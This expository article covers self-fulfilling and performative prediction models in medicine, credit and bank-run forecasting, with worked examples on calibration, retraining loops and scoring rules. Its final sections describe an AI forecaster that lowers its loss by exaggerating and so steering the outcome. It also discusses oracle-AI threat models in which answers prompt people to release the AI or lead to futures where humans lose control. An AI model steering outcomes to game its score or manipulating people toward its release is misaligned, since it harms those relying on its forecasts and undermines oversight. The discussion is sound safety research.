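| Those at highest risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at highest risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy centre is in the first row. The last row includes many preventive treatments. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk. A doctor who used to treat nobody starts giving a drug that halves the risk to everyone with a forecast above 20%. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that withdraws models when their AUC drops would withdraw this one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for working out afterwards whether a model may have done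 harm, not for approving new ones.

### Calibrated before and after

Their other main result concerns calibration. Let π₀(x) be 1 if the hospital used to treat group x and 0 if it didn't, and let π_f(x) be the same for the new policy. The change in the group's survival is then

(π_f(x) − π₀(x)) × (survival with treatment − survival without treatment).

For the fast group, this product is (0 − 1) × (0.4 − 0.2) = −0.2. A model that was calibrated before the new policy stays calibrated only if the product is zero for both groups, which means the treatment either stayed the same or changed only for patients whose outcome doesn't depend on it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

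"Useless" is slightly too strong, because the theorem covers only the predicted outcome. If the centre had treated only patients with more than a 50% risk of death, the fast group would have kept its radiotherapy and the slow group would have lost a treatment that wasn't prolonging anyone's life. Survival would have stayed at 40% and 70%, and the forecasts calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects, which was the purpose of the change.

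The proof also assumes that no two groups get the same forecast. A model with many features gives the same forecast to different kinds of patients, and the policy's effects on them can cancel out. Suppose a forecast of 40% covers two equally common kinds of patients, and losing the treatment lowers survival by 10 percentage points in one and raises it by 10 in the other. The forecast then stays calibrated even though the policy has changed which patients survive.

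According to a standard result in medical statistics, acting on calibrated forecasts is, on average, at least as good as treating everyone or no one, although it may harm subgroups. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) reviews a proof. The updated radiotherapy model is calibrated, yet treating everyone would keep 20 more patients alive. The proof doesn't cover this case because it compares policies by net benefit, which gives credit for treating patients who have the event and subtracts a penalty for treating those who don't. Like decision calibration, net benefit takes the outcomes as fixed, but radiotherapy changes how many patients survive.

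### How far the result reaches

Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the results, without patient data, for several thousand combinations of assumptions about group sizes, baseline risks and treatment effects. Before any difference between the groups was added, treatment could raise or lower the odds of the outcome by a factor of up to 2.5. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared under ordinary conditions, even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They also appeared when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other, a case the proof leaves open. The calculations suggest that the problem is easy to run into, but they don't show how many hospitals have done so.

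Ian Simpson, a biomedical informatics professor quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, said in April 2025 that the United Kingdom's health service did not use AI models of this kind very widely. He thought the problem was less acute for diagnostic tools, which are more common.

In real records, past policy is rarely uniform. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a pneumonia model meant to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had been treating them intensively. Sending them home would have been dangerous. But the forecasts would then have proved wrong, so the harm would have been easier to notice than at the radiotherapy centre.

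Doctors may also overrule the model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, separate the model's recommendation, the doctor's decision and the treatment the patient actually gets. They point out that we learn little from the rate at which doctors follow recommendations unless we know which patients they make exceptions for. Suppose 20 of the 100 patients with fast tumours would survive only with radiotherapy, and doctors overrule the model to treat 50 of the 100. They prevent about 10 of the 20 extra deaths if they choose at random, and all 20 if they can tell who will respond.

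Once the centre has stopped treating the fast group, its records won't reveal the mistake. Of the 80 who now die, 60 would have died even with radiotherapy, but nobody can tell which. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, and argues that both prevent doctors from learning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If hospitals refuse it to anyone with a forecast chance of survival below 10%, they may never notice that better machines have made it worthwhile for some of those patients.

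*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. At best, this would restore the original forecast of 40%, which is still below the centre's threshold, so the patients would still be denied radiotherapy.

### Adding treatment or taking it away

Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, respond to a different article's claim that prediction models without causal information may be futile or even harmful. They call this claim "overstated and misleading". They argue that if a treatment is known to reduce risk on average, it makes sense to offer it to people whose risk is high under current care. Their example is OxMIV, a tool that estimates the risk of violent offending among people with severe mental illness and can prompt extra follow-up visits or help with housing and drug use.

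This is compatible with van Amsterdam and colleagues' theorem. Offering a helpful treatment to people who weren't getting it does not harm them, whatever happens to the AUC. The remaining danger is that a treatment may help on average but hurt some people with high forecasts.

A hospital can also change how it uses a forecast without changing the model. In the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, the surgeon Ewen Harrison imagines a tool that predicts recovery after knee replacement. Doctors plan to offer intensive rehabilitation to the patients who need it most, but places are limited, so they give it to those with the best forecasts instead. The others get less physiotherapy and recover badly, which makes the forecasts appear correct.

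### Forecasting survival with and without treatment

The radiotherapy centre needed two survival forecasts for each patient, one with treatment and one without. The forecasts are 40% with treatment and 20% without for the fast group, and 70% either way for the slow group. Van Geloven and colleagues call this prediction under interventions.

They add that one forecast is sometimes enough. Patients at low risk without treatment may not need it, and doctors may decide against treating patients whose outlook is poor even with treatment. The second rule needs care because similar reasoning misled the centre. A treatment can't raise survival by more than the survival rate of the patients who receive it. If 2% of treated patients survive, the gain is at most two percentage points, but if 40% survive, it could be as much as 40 points. The 40% forecast looked poor only in comparison with the slow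 group's 70%.

The centre's old records contain no untreated patients, so the second forecast would have to come from somewhere else. Simply adding treatment to a model as another feature is risky. Van Geloven and colleagues show this with PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular disease built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, it gives a five-year risk of 15%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 11%. People on the medication probably already had worse health, in ways the model doesn't record, so the lower figure doesn't mean she should stop taking it.

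Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the treatment, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. With ordinary records, researchers must assume that they have measured everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Seyedsalehi and colleagues stress that nobody can test this assumption. They also note that checking the forecasts is hard, because no patient can be both treated and untreated. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) splits the check into two parts, first whether the treatment effects are right, and then whether the forecasts are accurate assuming those effects are right. For the first part, it suggests making the effects 10% or 20% larger or smaller to see how much the results change.

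### Testing the model as a treatment

Even if forecasts improve, it remains uncertain how doctors will use them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model's use directly, ideally in a cluster randomised trial. Researchers give randomly chosen doctors access to the model, then compare their patients' average outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction is easier but less reliable, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

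In the radiotherapy example, six-month survival would be 45% with the model and 55% without it. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 390 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more if patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. The verdict on the model would depend only on survival, whatever its AUC or calibration.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning forecasts at random as a more direct test of whether forecasts change outcomes. By their formula, if patients with fast tumours had a 40% chance of survival after a high forecast and 20% after a low one, about 40 patients per group would be enough for the expected difference to reach statistical significance. If the chances were 40% and 38%, each group would need about 4,600. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would require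 roughly twice as many patients in each case. They acknowledge that such experiments can be unethical in medicine, and a hospital probably wouldn't give random survival forecasts to people with cancer.

Developers also update models faster than anyone can run trials. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes combining data from earlier trials with newly enrolled patients. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier trial to calculate upper and lower limits on a new model's effect. In a simulation based on bail decisions, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, the limits on the average outcome under one new model were 0.43 and 0.76, and the true value was 0.73. The method assumes that predictions don't affect what they predict and that a correct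 prediction never does harm. Those assumptions may suit a model that reads X-rays, but the radiotherapy model violates both.

### What guidance asks for

The closest thing to clinical guidance on this problem is the recommendations that van Geloven and colleagues published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in July 2025. They want developers to state which treatment a model is meant to inform, how patients in the data came to receive that treatment, and what treatment each forecast assumes. They propose adding these items to TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, and PROBAST+AI, a tool for appraising them.

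Existing checklists concentrate on accuracy. *From algorithms to action* examines the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for prediction models and argues that a model can satisfy every item and still have unknown value to patients. The checklist helps ensure that forecasts are accurate as long as treatment stays the same, but the model is built to change treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found a similar emphasis in documents from the US and European medicines regulators, whose plans for monitoring AI after approval focus on predictive performance. Under such monitoring, the radiotherapy model would fail its first calibration check and pass every one after the update, while the centre kept withholding radiotherapy from the same patients.

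## An intensive-care warning for which no correct probability exists

One update recalibrated the radiotherapy model because the new forecasts fell on the same sides of the treatment threshold as the old ones. If an update instead moves a forecast across the threshold, the hospital changes its treatment again and the new forecast is wrong too. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example where this happens with every update. An intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

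No forecast can be right for these patients. With a forecast of 70% or less, they get no extra care and 90% of them die, so the forecast is at least 20 points too low. With a forecast above 70%, they get the care and 20% die, so the forecast is more than 50 points too high. The pencil argument that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use does not apply, because f(p) drops from 0.9 to 0.2 at the threshold without meeting the diagonal.

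Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call such forecasts self-negating, which is what Merton meant by a suicidal prophecy.

Whether a correct forecast exists depends on the risk threshold above which the unit gives extra care. If the threshold were 10%, a forecast of 20% would trigger the care and be correct. If it were 95%, a forecast of 90% would be correct, but it wouldn't trigger the care, and 90% of the patients would die. For any threshold from 20% up to just below 90%, no forecast is correct. The unit can't simply choose 10%, because it would then have to give extra care to many patients who would probably survive without it.

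### Retraining from one error to the other

Suppose the unit retrains its model every year on the previous year's patients. The oldest records come from before it offered extra care, so the first forecast is a 90% risk of death. All these patients then get the care and 20% die, so the next forecast is 20%. Nobody gets the care that year, 90% die, and the forecast returns to 90%. Over time, an average of 55% of patients die, compared with 20% if the unit had kept its first forecast.

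Including older data makes the forecast steadier. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models deteriorate, describes research on feedback loops in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. In the intensive-care example, if every year counts equally, the forecasts are 90%, 55%, 67%, 73%, 62% and so on, gradually approaching 70%. Since each forecast is the average of all past death rates, those rates must also average about 70%. The steadier method therefore leads to about 70 deaths per 100 patients instead of 55.

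Hudson describes a similar result for gradient descent, the usual method of training a model in small steps. The training keeps pushing the forecast back and forth across the threshold. An auditor who grouped all the forecasts near 70% would find them well calibrated, although each one was wrong by at least 20 points. This relies on the same averaging that Perdomo's proof allows.

### The forecast with the lowest loss

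Since no forecast is correct, a developer might choose the one with the lowest Brier loss. The expected loss is (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)), which gives these results:

| Forecast | Deaths per 100 patients | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | 0.58 |
| 70% | 90 | 0.13 |
| 71% | 20 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.65 |

A forecast of exactly 70% has the lowest loss. Lower forecasts are further from the 90% death rate without extra care, and higher ones trigger the extra care, which brings the death rate well below the forecast. Hudson points out that the 70% forecast also causes the highest mortality. Raising it by one point would save 70 of every 100 patients but more than triple the loss.

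Some of the 70% forecast's advantage comes from keeping patients in a more predictable condition. The unpredictability term f(p)(1 − f(p)) is 0.09 when 90% of patients die and 0.16 when 20% do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, where a model gets better at predicting an existing population, from steering, where its predictions change that population.

Ordinary training fits forecasts to past outcomes without accounting for how new forecasts will change future outcomes, so it does not steer a model toward 70%. Hudson lists several ways a model could still come to exploit its own influence. For example, it might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might select among models by their results. If a hospital tried three models that gave these patients 20%, 70% and 90%, and kept whichever had the lowest Brier loss in use, it would choose the 70% model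 even if nobody meant to reward a forecast that led to care being withheld.

### When care rises with the forecast

The unit could avoid the sudden jump by giving extra care to a share of these patients equal to the forecast. With a forecast of 60%, for example, 60 out of 100 would get it. Mortality is then

f(p) = 0.9(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.9 − 0.7p.

This function is continuous, so a self-consistent forecast exists. Solving p = 0.9 − 0.7p gives about 53%.

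Retraining now leads to that forecast of 53%. Starting from 90%, the next forecasts are 27%, 71%, 40% and 62%. Each is on the opposite side of 53% from the one before and 70% as far away, so it takes eleven rounds to get within one percentage point. With yearly retraining, this takes eleven years, and 71% of the patients die in the second year.

The final forecast is calibrated and further retraining would not change it, but 53% of the patients still die. If the unit had reported 100%, everyone would have received extra care and only 20% would have died. That report would be wrong by 80 points, with a Brier loss of 0.80 instead of 0.25. Reporting 100% would help only if the unit had enough staff and beds to treat everyone. If it could treat only half of these patients, mortality would be at least 55% whatever the forecast.

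### Stability and optimality

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "performative prediction" and developed a general theory of these feedback loops. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. The distribution map, D, can represent changes in outcomes, as in intensive care, and changes in people's features, as when loan applicants close a credit line to look safer. The reaction function f is a simple case in which there is one forecast and it affects only the outcome.

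If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss on a case Z, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A model θ_S is performatively stable if, among all θ, it minimises

E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_S).

The model θ_S is stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θ_S produced, whereas an optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would produce itself. For a single forecast and squared loss, stability means f(p) = p. With the 70% threshold, the intensive-care unit therefore has an optimal forecast but no stable one.

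The stable and optimal forecasts can differ even when both exist, as an example in the same paper shows with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If, for illustration, the true chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5), where p is the forecast chance of heads, the stable forecast is 75%. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. As with the bank customer, exaggerating lowers the expected loss because it makes the outcome more predictable.

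Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that stability is much easier to verify than optimality. A hospital can retrain its model on data collected while the model was in use and see whether it changes. To verify optimality, the hospital would need to know how every other possible model would have performed on the data resulting from that other model's use.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call the usual practice of retraining on the latest data repeated risk minimisation. Each new model θ_{t+1} minimises the expected loss on data from D(θ_t), the distribution produced by its predecessor. They prove that this process converges to a unique stable model if

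ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, which means that if the parameters change by some distance, the data distribution changes by at most ε times that distance. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The loss must curve upwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ, and β limits how fast its gradient can change.

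For a single forecast and squared loss, γ and β are both 2, and ε is the largest absolute slope of f. The condition therefore requires a one-point change in the forecast to change mortality by less than one point. In the unit with gradual care, mortality changes by 0.7 points, so each round of retraining leaves 70% of the previous error. At the 70% threshold the slope is infinite, so the guarantee does not apply.

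Retraining can fail even when f is continuous. Suppose the unit gives no extra care below a forecast of 50%, gives it to everyone above 90%, and steadily increases the share of patients who get it in between. Mortality then falls by 1.75 points for each point the forecast rises in that range. A self-consistent forecast exists at about 65%, but retraining from 90% still swings between 20% and 90%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) proves a matching result for medical risk scores when higher scores lead to more intervention and lower risk. If the slope at the self-consistent score is −1 or steeper, retraining ends up alternating between two values unless it starts at that score.

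Moving the forecast only halfway towards the latest death rate would solve this particular problem, because each move would more than halve the forecast's distance from 65%. When a higher forecast instead makes the event more likely, stronger reactions can produce several self-consistent forecasts, as in a bank run.

To see how retraining behaves on realistic data, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues simulated a bank whose loan applicants adapt to its credit-scoring model. They used records of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could change three of their ten recorded features, including the number of open credit lines, and weighed a better score against a penalty for each change. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly but not when they reacted strongly. Retraining by small gradient steps also converged in some cases where the theorem for that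 method did not guarantee it, so the theorems' conditions were cautious. Because applicants changed only how risky they looked, not their chance of defaulting, the simulation tests whether retraining converges but not whether the resulting forecasts do harm.

### How close is close?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also prove that under suitable conditions, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most

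2Lε/γ,

where L limits how much the loss can change when the data change. In the unit with gradual care, L is 1, ε is 0.7 and γ is 2, so the two forecasts can be at most 70 points apart. In fact they are less than one point apart, at about 53% and 52%. For the bank customer with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the limit is 50 points and the actual gap is 40, since the stable forecast is 60% and the optimal one is 100%.

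Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model's performative risk can be far from the lowest possible. They identify conditions under which performative risk is convex, meaning that it has no misleading local minima, and give algorithms that minimise it directly. These algorithms would help a bank that wants the best score but would do almost nothing for the intensive-care patients, whose mortality is slightly higher under the optimal forecast of 52% than under the stable one. Performative risk measures only forecast errors unless the developer includes deaths in the loss function.

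### What a stable forecast tells a patient

A stable forecast will match the outcomes that follow its use, as long as people keep responding to it in the same way. Liley, Emerson and colleagues add that users are more likely to trust a model whose forecasts don't keep changing. 53% is the right number for a planner who needs to know what share of these patients will die under the unit's current policy.

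A patient's family would find the 53% forecast less useful. Patients who get extra care have a 20% risk of death and those who don't have a 90% risk, so no patient has a 53% risk once their treatment is decided. The family would also want to know what extra care could do for the patient, and for that they would need separate forecasts with and without it.

The requirement that people keep responding in the same way is also demanding. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the basic theory assumes the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But doctors who have seen a forecast move from 90% to 27% and back to 71% may stop believing it. If they then respond to every forecast with less extra care, f changes and 53% is no longer stable.

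### Retraining real hospital models

Akhil Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai studied this problem in a simulation published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that they used data from 130,000 critical-care admissions to simulate models that predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days. After one round of retraining, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% if a kidney-injury model had already been in use, and two models introduced together reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

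The losses arise because doctors save some of the patients the model flags. Those patients' records show dangerous symptoms followed by survival, so the retrained model learns that the symptoms are less dangerous than they are. A model for one condition can affect a model for another in the same way, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. The researchers simulated how doctors would respond, so the percentages were not measured in hospitals that had used the models. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems record which patients' care a prediction has influenced. Without that record, developers can't tell which outcomes a model has changed.

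Retraining has worked better in other simulations. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that uses emergency triage data to predict which patients a hospital will admit. Over six simulated years, from 2018 to 2023, half-yearly retraining raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. Most of the original model's deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, during the Covid pandemic. These results are compatible with Vaid's, because retraining helps a model adjust to outside changes but can distort its predictions when the model itself caused the changes. Liley, Emerson and colleagues argue that routine updating goes wrong when it treats changes caused by the model as outside changes.

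Scotland faced this problem when it updated SPARRA, a national score that estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors can use the score to decide who needs more support. The third version had been in use since about 2012, so it may have influenced the 2013 to 2018 records used to build the fourth. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, warn that if doctors had successfully helped people with a certain risk factor, the new version might treat that factor as harmless. Doctors who relied on the new score could then withdraw the help that had kept those people out of hospital.

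Keeping the old version would also mean missing more of the people at risk. Of the 50,000 people each version ranked as most at risk, the new version's group included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die. Liley, Bohner and colleagues therefore suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores. In their tests this slightly worsened both calibration and AUC, which they accept to avoid underestimating anyone's risk. In the intensive-care unit with the 70% threshold, the same rule would stop the swings, because doctors would see the old forecast of 90% instead of the new one of 20%, and the patients would keep getting extra care. But the rule could also keep scores high after a risk had fallen for some other reason.

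Another solution is to withhold the score for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a hold-out set, and retrain the model only on their outcomes. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating needs recent data on what happens when doctors don't have the model. It assumes that doctors read a score as the risk under ordinary care without the model, which is 90% for the intensive-care patients. A hold-out set would keep the forecast at 90%, but the patients in it would go without extra care, so about 45 in a group of 50 would die instead of 10.

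### Limiting the harm while the system changes

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, set a limit on expected loss and adjust only the decision threshold. They begin with a threshold so cautious that the loss is zero, for example by approving no loans automatically. After each round, they collect new data and relax the threshold as far as they can while keeping the observed loss, plus one margin for sampling error and another for people's reactions to the new threshold, below the limit. The reaction margin grows with the size of the change, so the threshold moves in small steps when strong reactions are expected.

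With a probability the user chooses, the loss provably stays below the limit at every step and ends close to it. A simulation based on credit records used a limit of 0.3, a probability of 90% and 2,000 applicants per round. Applicants could lower their predicted risk by 30 points if that was enough to get them approved. The loss stayed within the limit when the reaction margin was large enough, including at some margins smaller than the proof requires.

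A hospital could use this method by starting with extra care for everyone and gradually raising the threshold, while limiting deaths among patients who don't get the care. This would avoid the years of 90% mortality that retraining can cause. However, the hospital would have to guess how strongly outcomes might react before seeing them. The method also needs outcomes to change gradually with the threshold. If every patient has a forecast of 90%, moving the threshold from 89% to 91% takes extra care away from all of them at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may sometimes never get beyond the initial safe threshold.

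### Finding out whether a forecast changes outcomes

All these remedies depend on knowing that the forecast affects the outcome, and a model's accuracy alone can't show this. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that once a model influences care, developers have to define in causal terms what they are monitoring. That choice determines whether they can rely on ordinary records or need an experiment.

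The test that Gower-Winter and Krempl proposed, which assigns forecasts at random, is one such experiment. Without random assignment, patients with high forecasts would usually differ from those with low ones, so a difference in their death rates would not show whether the forecasts had an effect. Researchers can also run the test before anyone trains a model, while they are still collecting data.

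For a 5% significance level, they estimate that each group needs

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

people, where s is the sum of the two groups' event rates and d is the difference between them. For the intensive-care patients, s is 1.1 and d is 0.7, which gives about four patients per group. That is too few to trust the approximation behind the formula, but it shows how obvious such a large effect would be. With 100 patients per group and a 90% death rate after low forecasts, the rate after high forecasts would have to be about 80% or lower for the expected difference to count as significant. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the range of effects too small to detect with the available sample a region of indistinguishability.

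The formula assumes that forecasts affect everyone in the same way. If a high forecast reduced mortality from 60% to 40% for half the patients and raised it from 40% to 60% for the rest, overall mortality would be 50% with or without the high forecast, and the test would detect no effect.

If the unit could ethically run the experiment, it would find that 90% of patients die after a low forecast and 20% after a high one, which would show that its forecasts were performative. Since the forecast affects these patients only through the extra care, their risk of death is also 90% without that care and 20% with it. The unit could report both risks instead of searching for a single number.

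## A bank-run forecast with three self-consistent answers

The intensive-care unit had no correct forecast to give. Other forecasters have several, and then accuracy alone can't tell them which to publish. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so a forecast of p makes the true chance of a run

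f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts comes true if the newspaper prints it. The table shows what happens after these and two other forecasts.

| Forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

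The last row follows from f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946. A forecast of 100% loses 1 if there is no run and nothing if there is one, so its expected loss is 0.054. Every other forecast has a higher expected loss, so an AI that minimized expected loss would forecast a run at 100%. The bank would then have a 5.4% chance of escaping a run, compared with 90% after a forecast of 10%.

As with the bank customer in the credit example, exaggerating lowers the AI's expected loss because it makes the outcome more predictable. Raising the forecast from 90% to 100% adds 0.003 to the loss for inaccuracy but takes 0.039 off the unpredictability term, f(p)(1 − f(p)). The AI is like a trader who has bet heavily on a run and can make one more likely by bidding up the odds. The trader gains by overpaying for the last few bets because doing so makes the earlier ones more valuable.

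### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

With Brier loss, a best-scoring forecast anywhere between 0% and 100% satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function at p. The error is the slope times the forecast's distance from 50%, so the best-scoring forecast is self-consistent only if it is exactly 50% or the slope happens to be zero there. At the bank's three self-consistent forecasts the slopes are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64.

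Oesterheld and colleagues prove that switching to another strictly proper scoring rule, one under which no other report does as well as the true belief, doesn't remove the problem. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some reaction function makes that probability the only self-consistent forecast but gives another forecast a better score. The proof starts with people so trusting that every forecast comes true, and some other forecast scores better than the chosen one. If their trust then weakens very slightly, only the chosen forecast still comes true, but the other is barely wrong and keeps most of its advantage.

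A second theorem shows that such cases are normal. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, in a way that gives no particular value or slope a positive probability, there is zero chance that a best-scoring forecast between 0% and 100% is also self-consistent. The theorem counts even an error of a hundredth of a point as a failure, so how much this matters depends on the size of the error.

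For the Brier loss, the error is at most half the steepest slope of f. If a ten-point change in the forecast never moves the outcome's probability by more than two points, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most ten points. The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Its limit is tighter, at about 0.22 times the slope, or 4.5 points in the same case. It also penalises false certainty without limit, so in the bank example a forecaster scored by it would announce about 97% rather than 100%, and the chance of a run would be about 94%.

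The limit for the Brier loss can't be improved for slopes up to 0.5. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the only self-consistent forecast is 51%. The best-scoring forecast is then 100%, and the event happens 75.5% of the time when that forecast is given. The forecaster is wrong by almost 25 points and has also raised a nearly even chance to about three in four.

Oesterheld and colleagues also generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes. They dropped 52 that took more than two minutes to solve and found the forecast with the lowest Brier loss for each of the other 948. They measured each forecast's inaccuracy as the square root of the sum of the squared errors for the five outcomes. The mean was 0.10, about the same as a forecaster would get by overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. A quarter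 of the cases were below 0.042 and a quarter above 0.138. The error was larger when the self-consistent forecast was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability. This distance mattered somewhat more than the strength of the reaction. The theoretical limits were loose here, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average. These results show that large errors can occur without contrived examples, but the reactions were random, so we can't infer much about how common such errors are among real depositors or patients.

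### Rules that make honesty nearly optimal

When an event has only two outcomes, a developer who knows how steep the reaction can be is able to design a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with exponential rules. In a simplified version, the forecaster earns

e^(Kp) × (1/K + y − p),

where y is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a higher score is better. The error is then at most the slope of f divided by K. With K = 100, the newspaper's AI would announce about 91.5%, and the chance of a run would be about 90.9%.

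However, this rule penalizes the same misreport 17 million times as heavily when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. If a human expert lost one cent for the misreport at one half, they would lose about $170,000 at two thirds. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half, where errors would hardly affect its score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that penalties vary in this way under every rule with a comparable guarantee, and that the variation grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

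With three or more outcomes, even impractical scoring rules fail. Suppose the newspaper forecasts whether the bank will survive alone, need a government rescue or close. Under any proper rule, many different forecasts would earn the same score if they were honest. The forecaster can move among them with little loss of score, and under some reaction functions the move raises the score by making the outcome more predictable. The proof shows that, in the worst case, an error roughly proportional to the strength of the reaction is unavoidable, but for weak reactions the error it establishes is only about 0.013 times the slope. This rules out a perfect scoring rule but leaves open whether some rule could keep errors small enough for most purposes.

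### Choosing among honest forecasts

Even if the developer could restrict the AI to honest forecasts, the AI would still have to choose between publishing 10%, 60% and 90%. Under any rule that strictly rewards true beliefs, the expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the probability, so it is highest at one end of the available range, and the AI would never choose 60%. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so an AI choosing by score would be indifferent between a bank that will probably survive and one that probably won't.

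The exponential rule breaks the tie, but arbitrarily. As written above, it selects the honest forecast with the highest chance of a run. If the developer applies the same formula to the chance of no run, which is equally valid, the AI announces a figure close to 10%. The developer's choice of which outcome to put in the formula therefore changes how likely a run is, perhaps without the developer noticing.

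Researchers who worry about very capable AI have studied this choice as the oracle problem. An AI oracle can affect the world only by answering questions, but Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that answers can still change a great deal. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one answer would lead people to release it from its restrictions, because a design that is safe under those conditions should be safe under milder ones. Abram Demski's 2019 story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", about a prediction service that can shape what it predicts, is the highest-rated post on LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* page.

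*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post by Rubi and Johannes, who co-wrote the bank-run paper, explains why it is awkward to tell the oracle to pick the best self-consistent answer. The oracle would then need to know what is good for people, and it was restricted to answering questions largely to avoid that requirement. If it instead picks whichever answer is easiest to get right, they fear the consequences could be severe, because human life is hard to predict and the most predictable futures may be ones in which people are dead or no longer in control.

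That fear is about systems with far more influence than a newspaper forecast. The bank example requires only readers who react to the forecast and a procedure that searches for the best expected score.

### Training that treats the outcome as given

Much of the worry depends on whether real training includes that search, and ordinary training may not. When the forecast changes slightly, the expected Brier loss changes at a rate of

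2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

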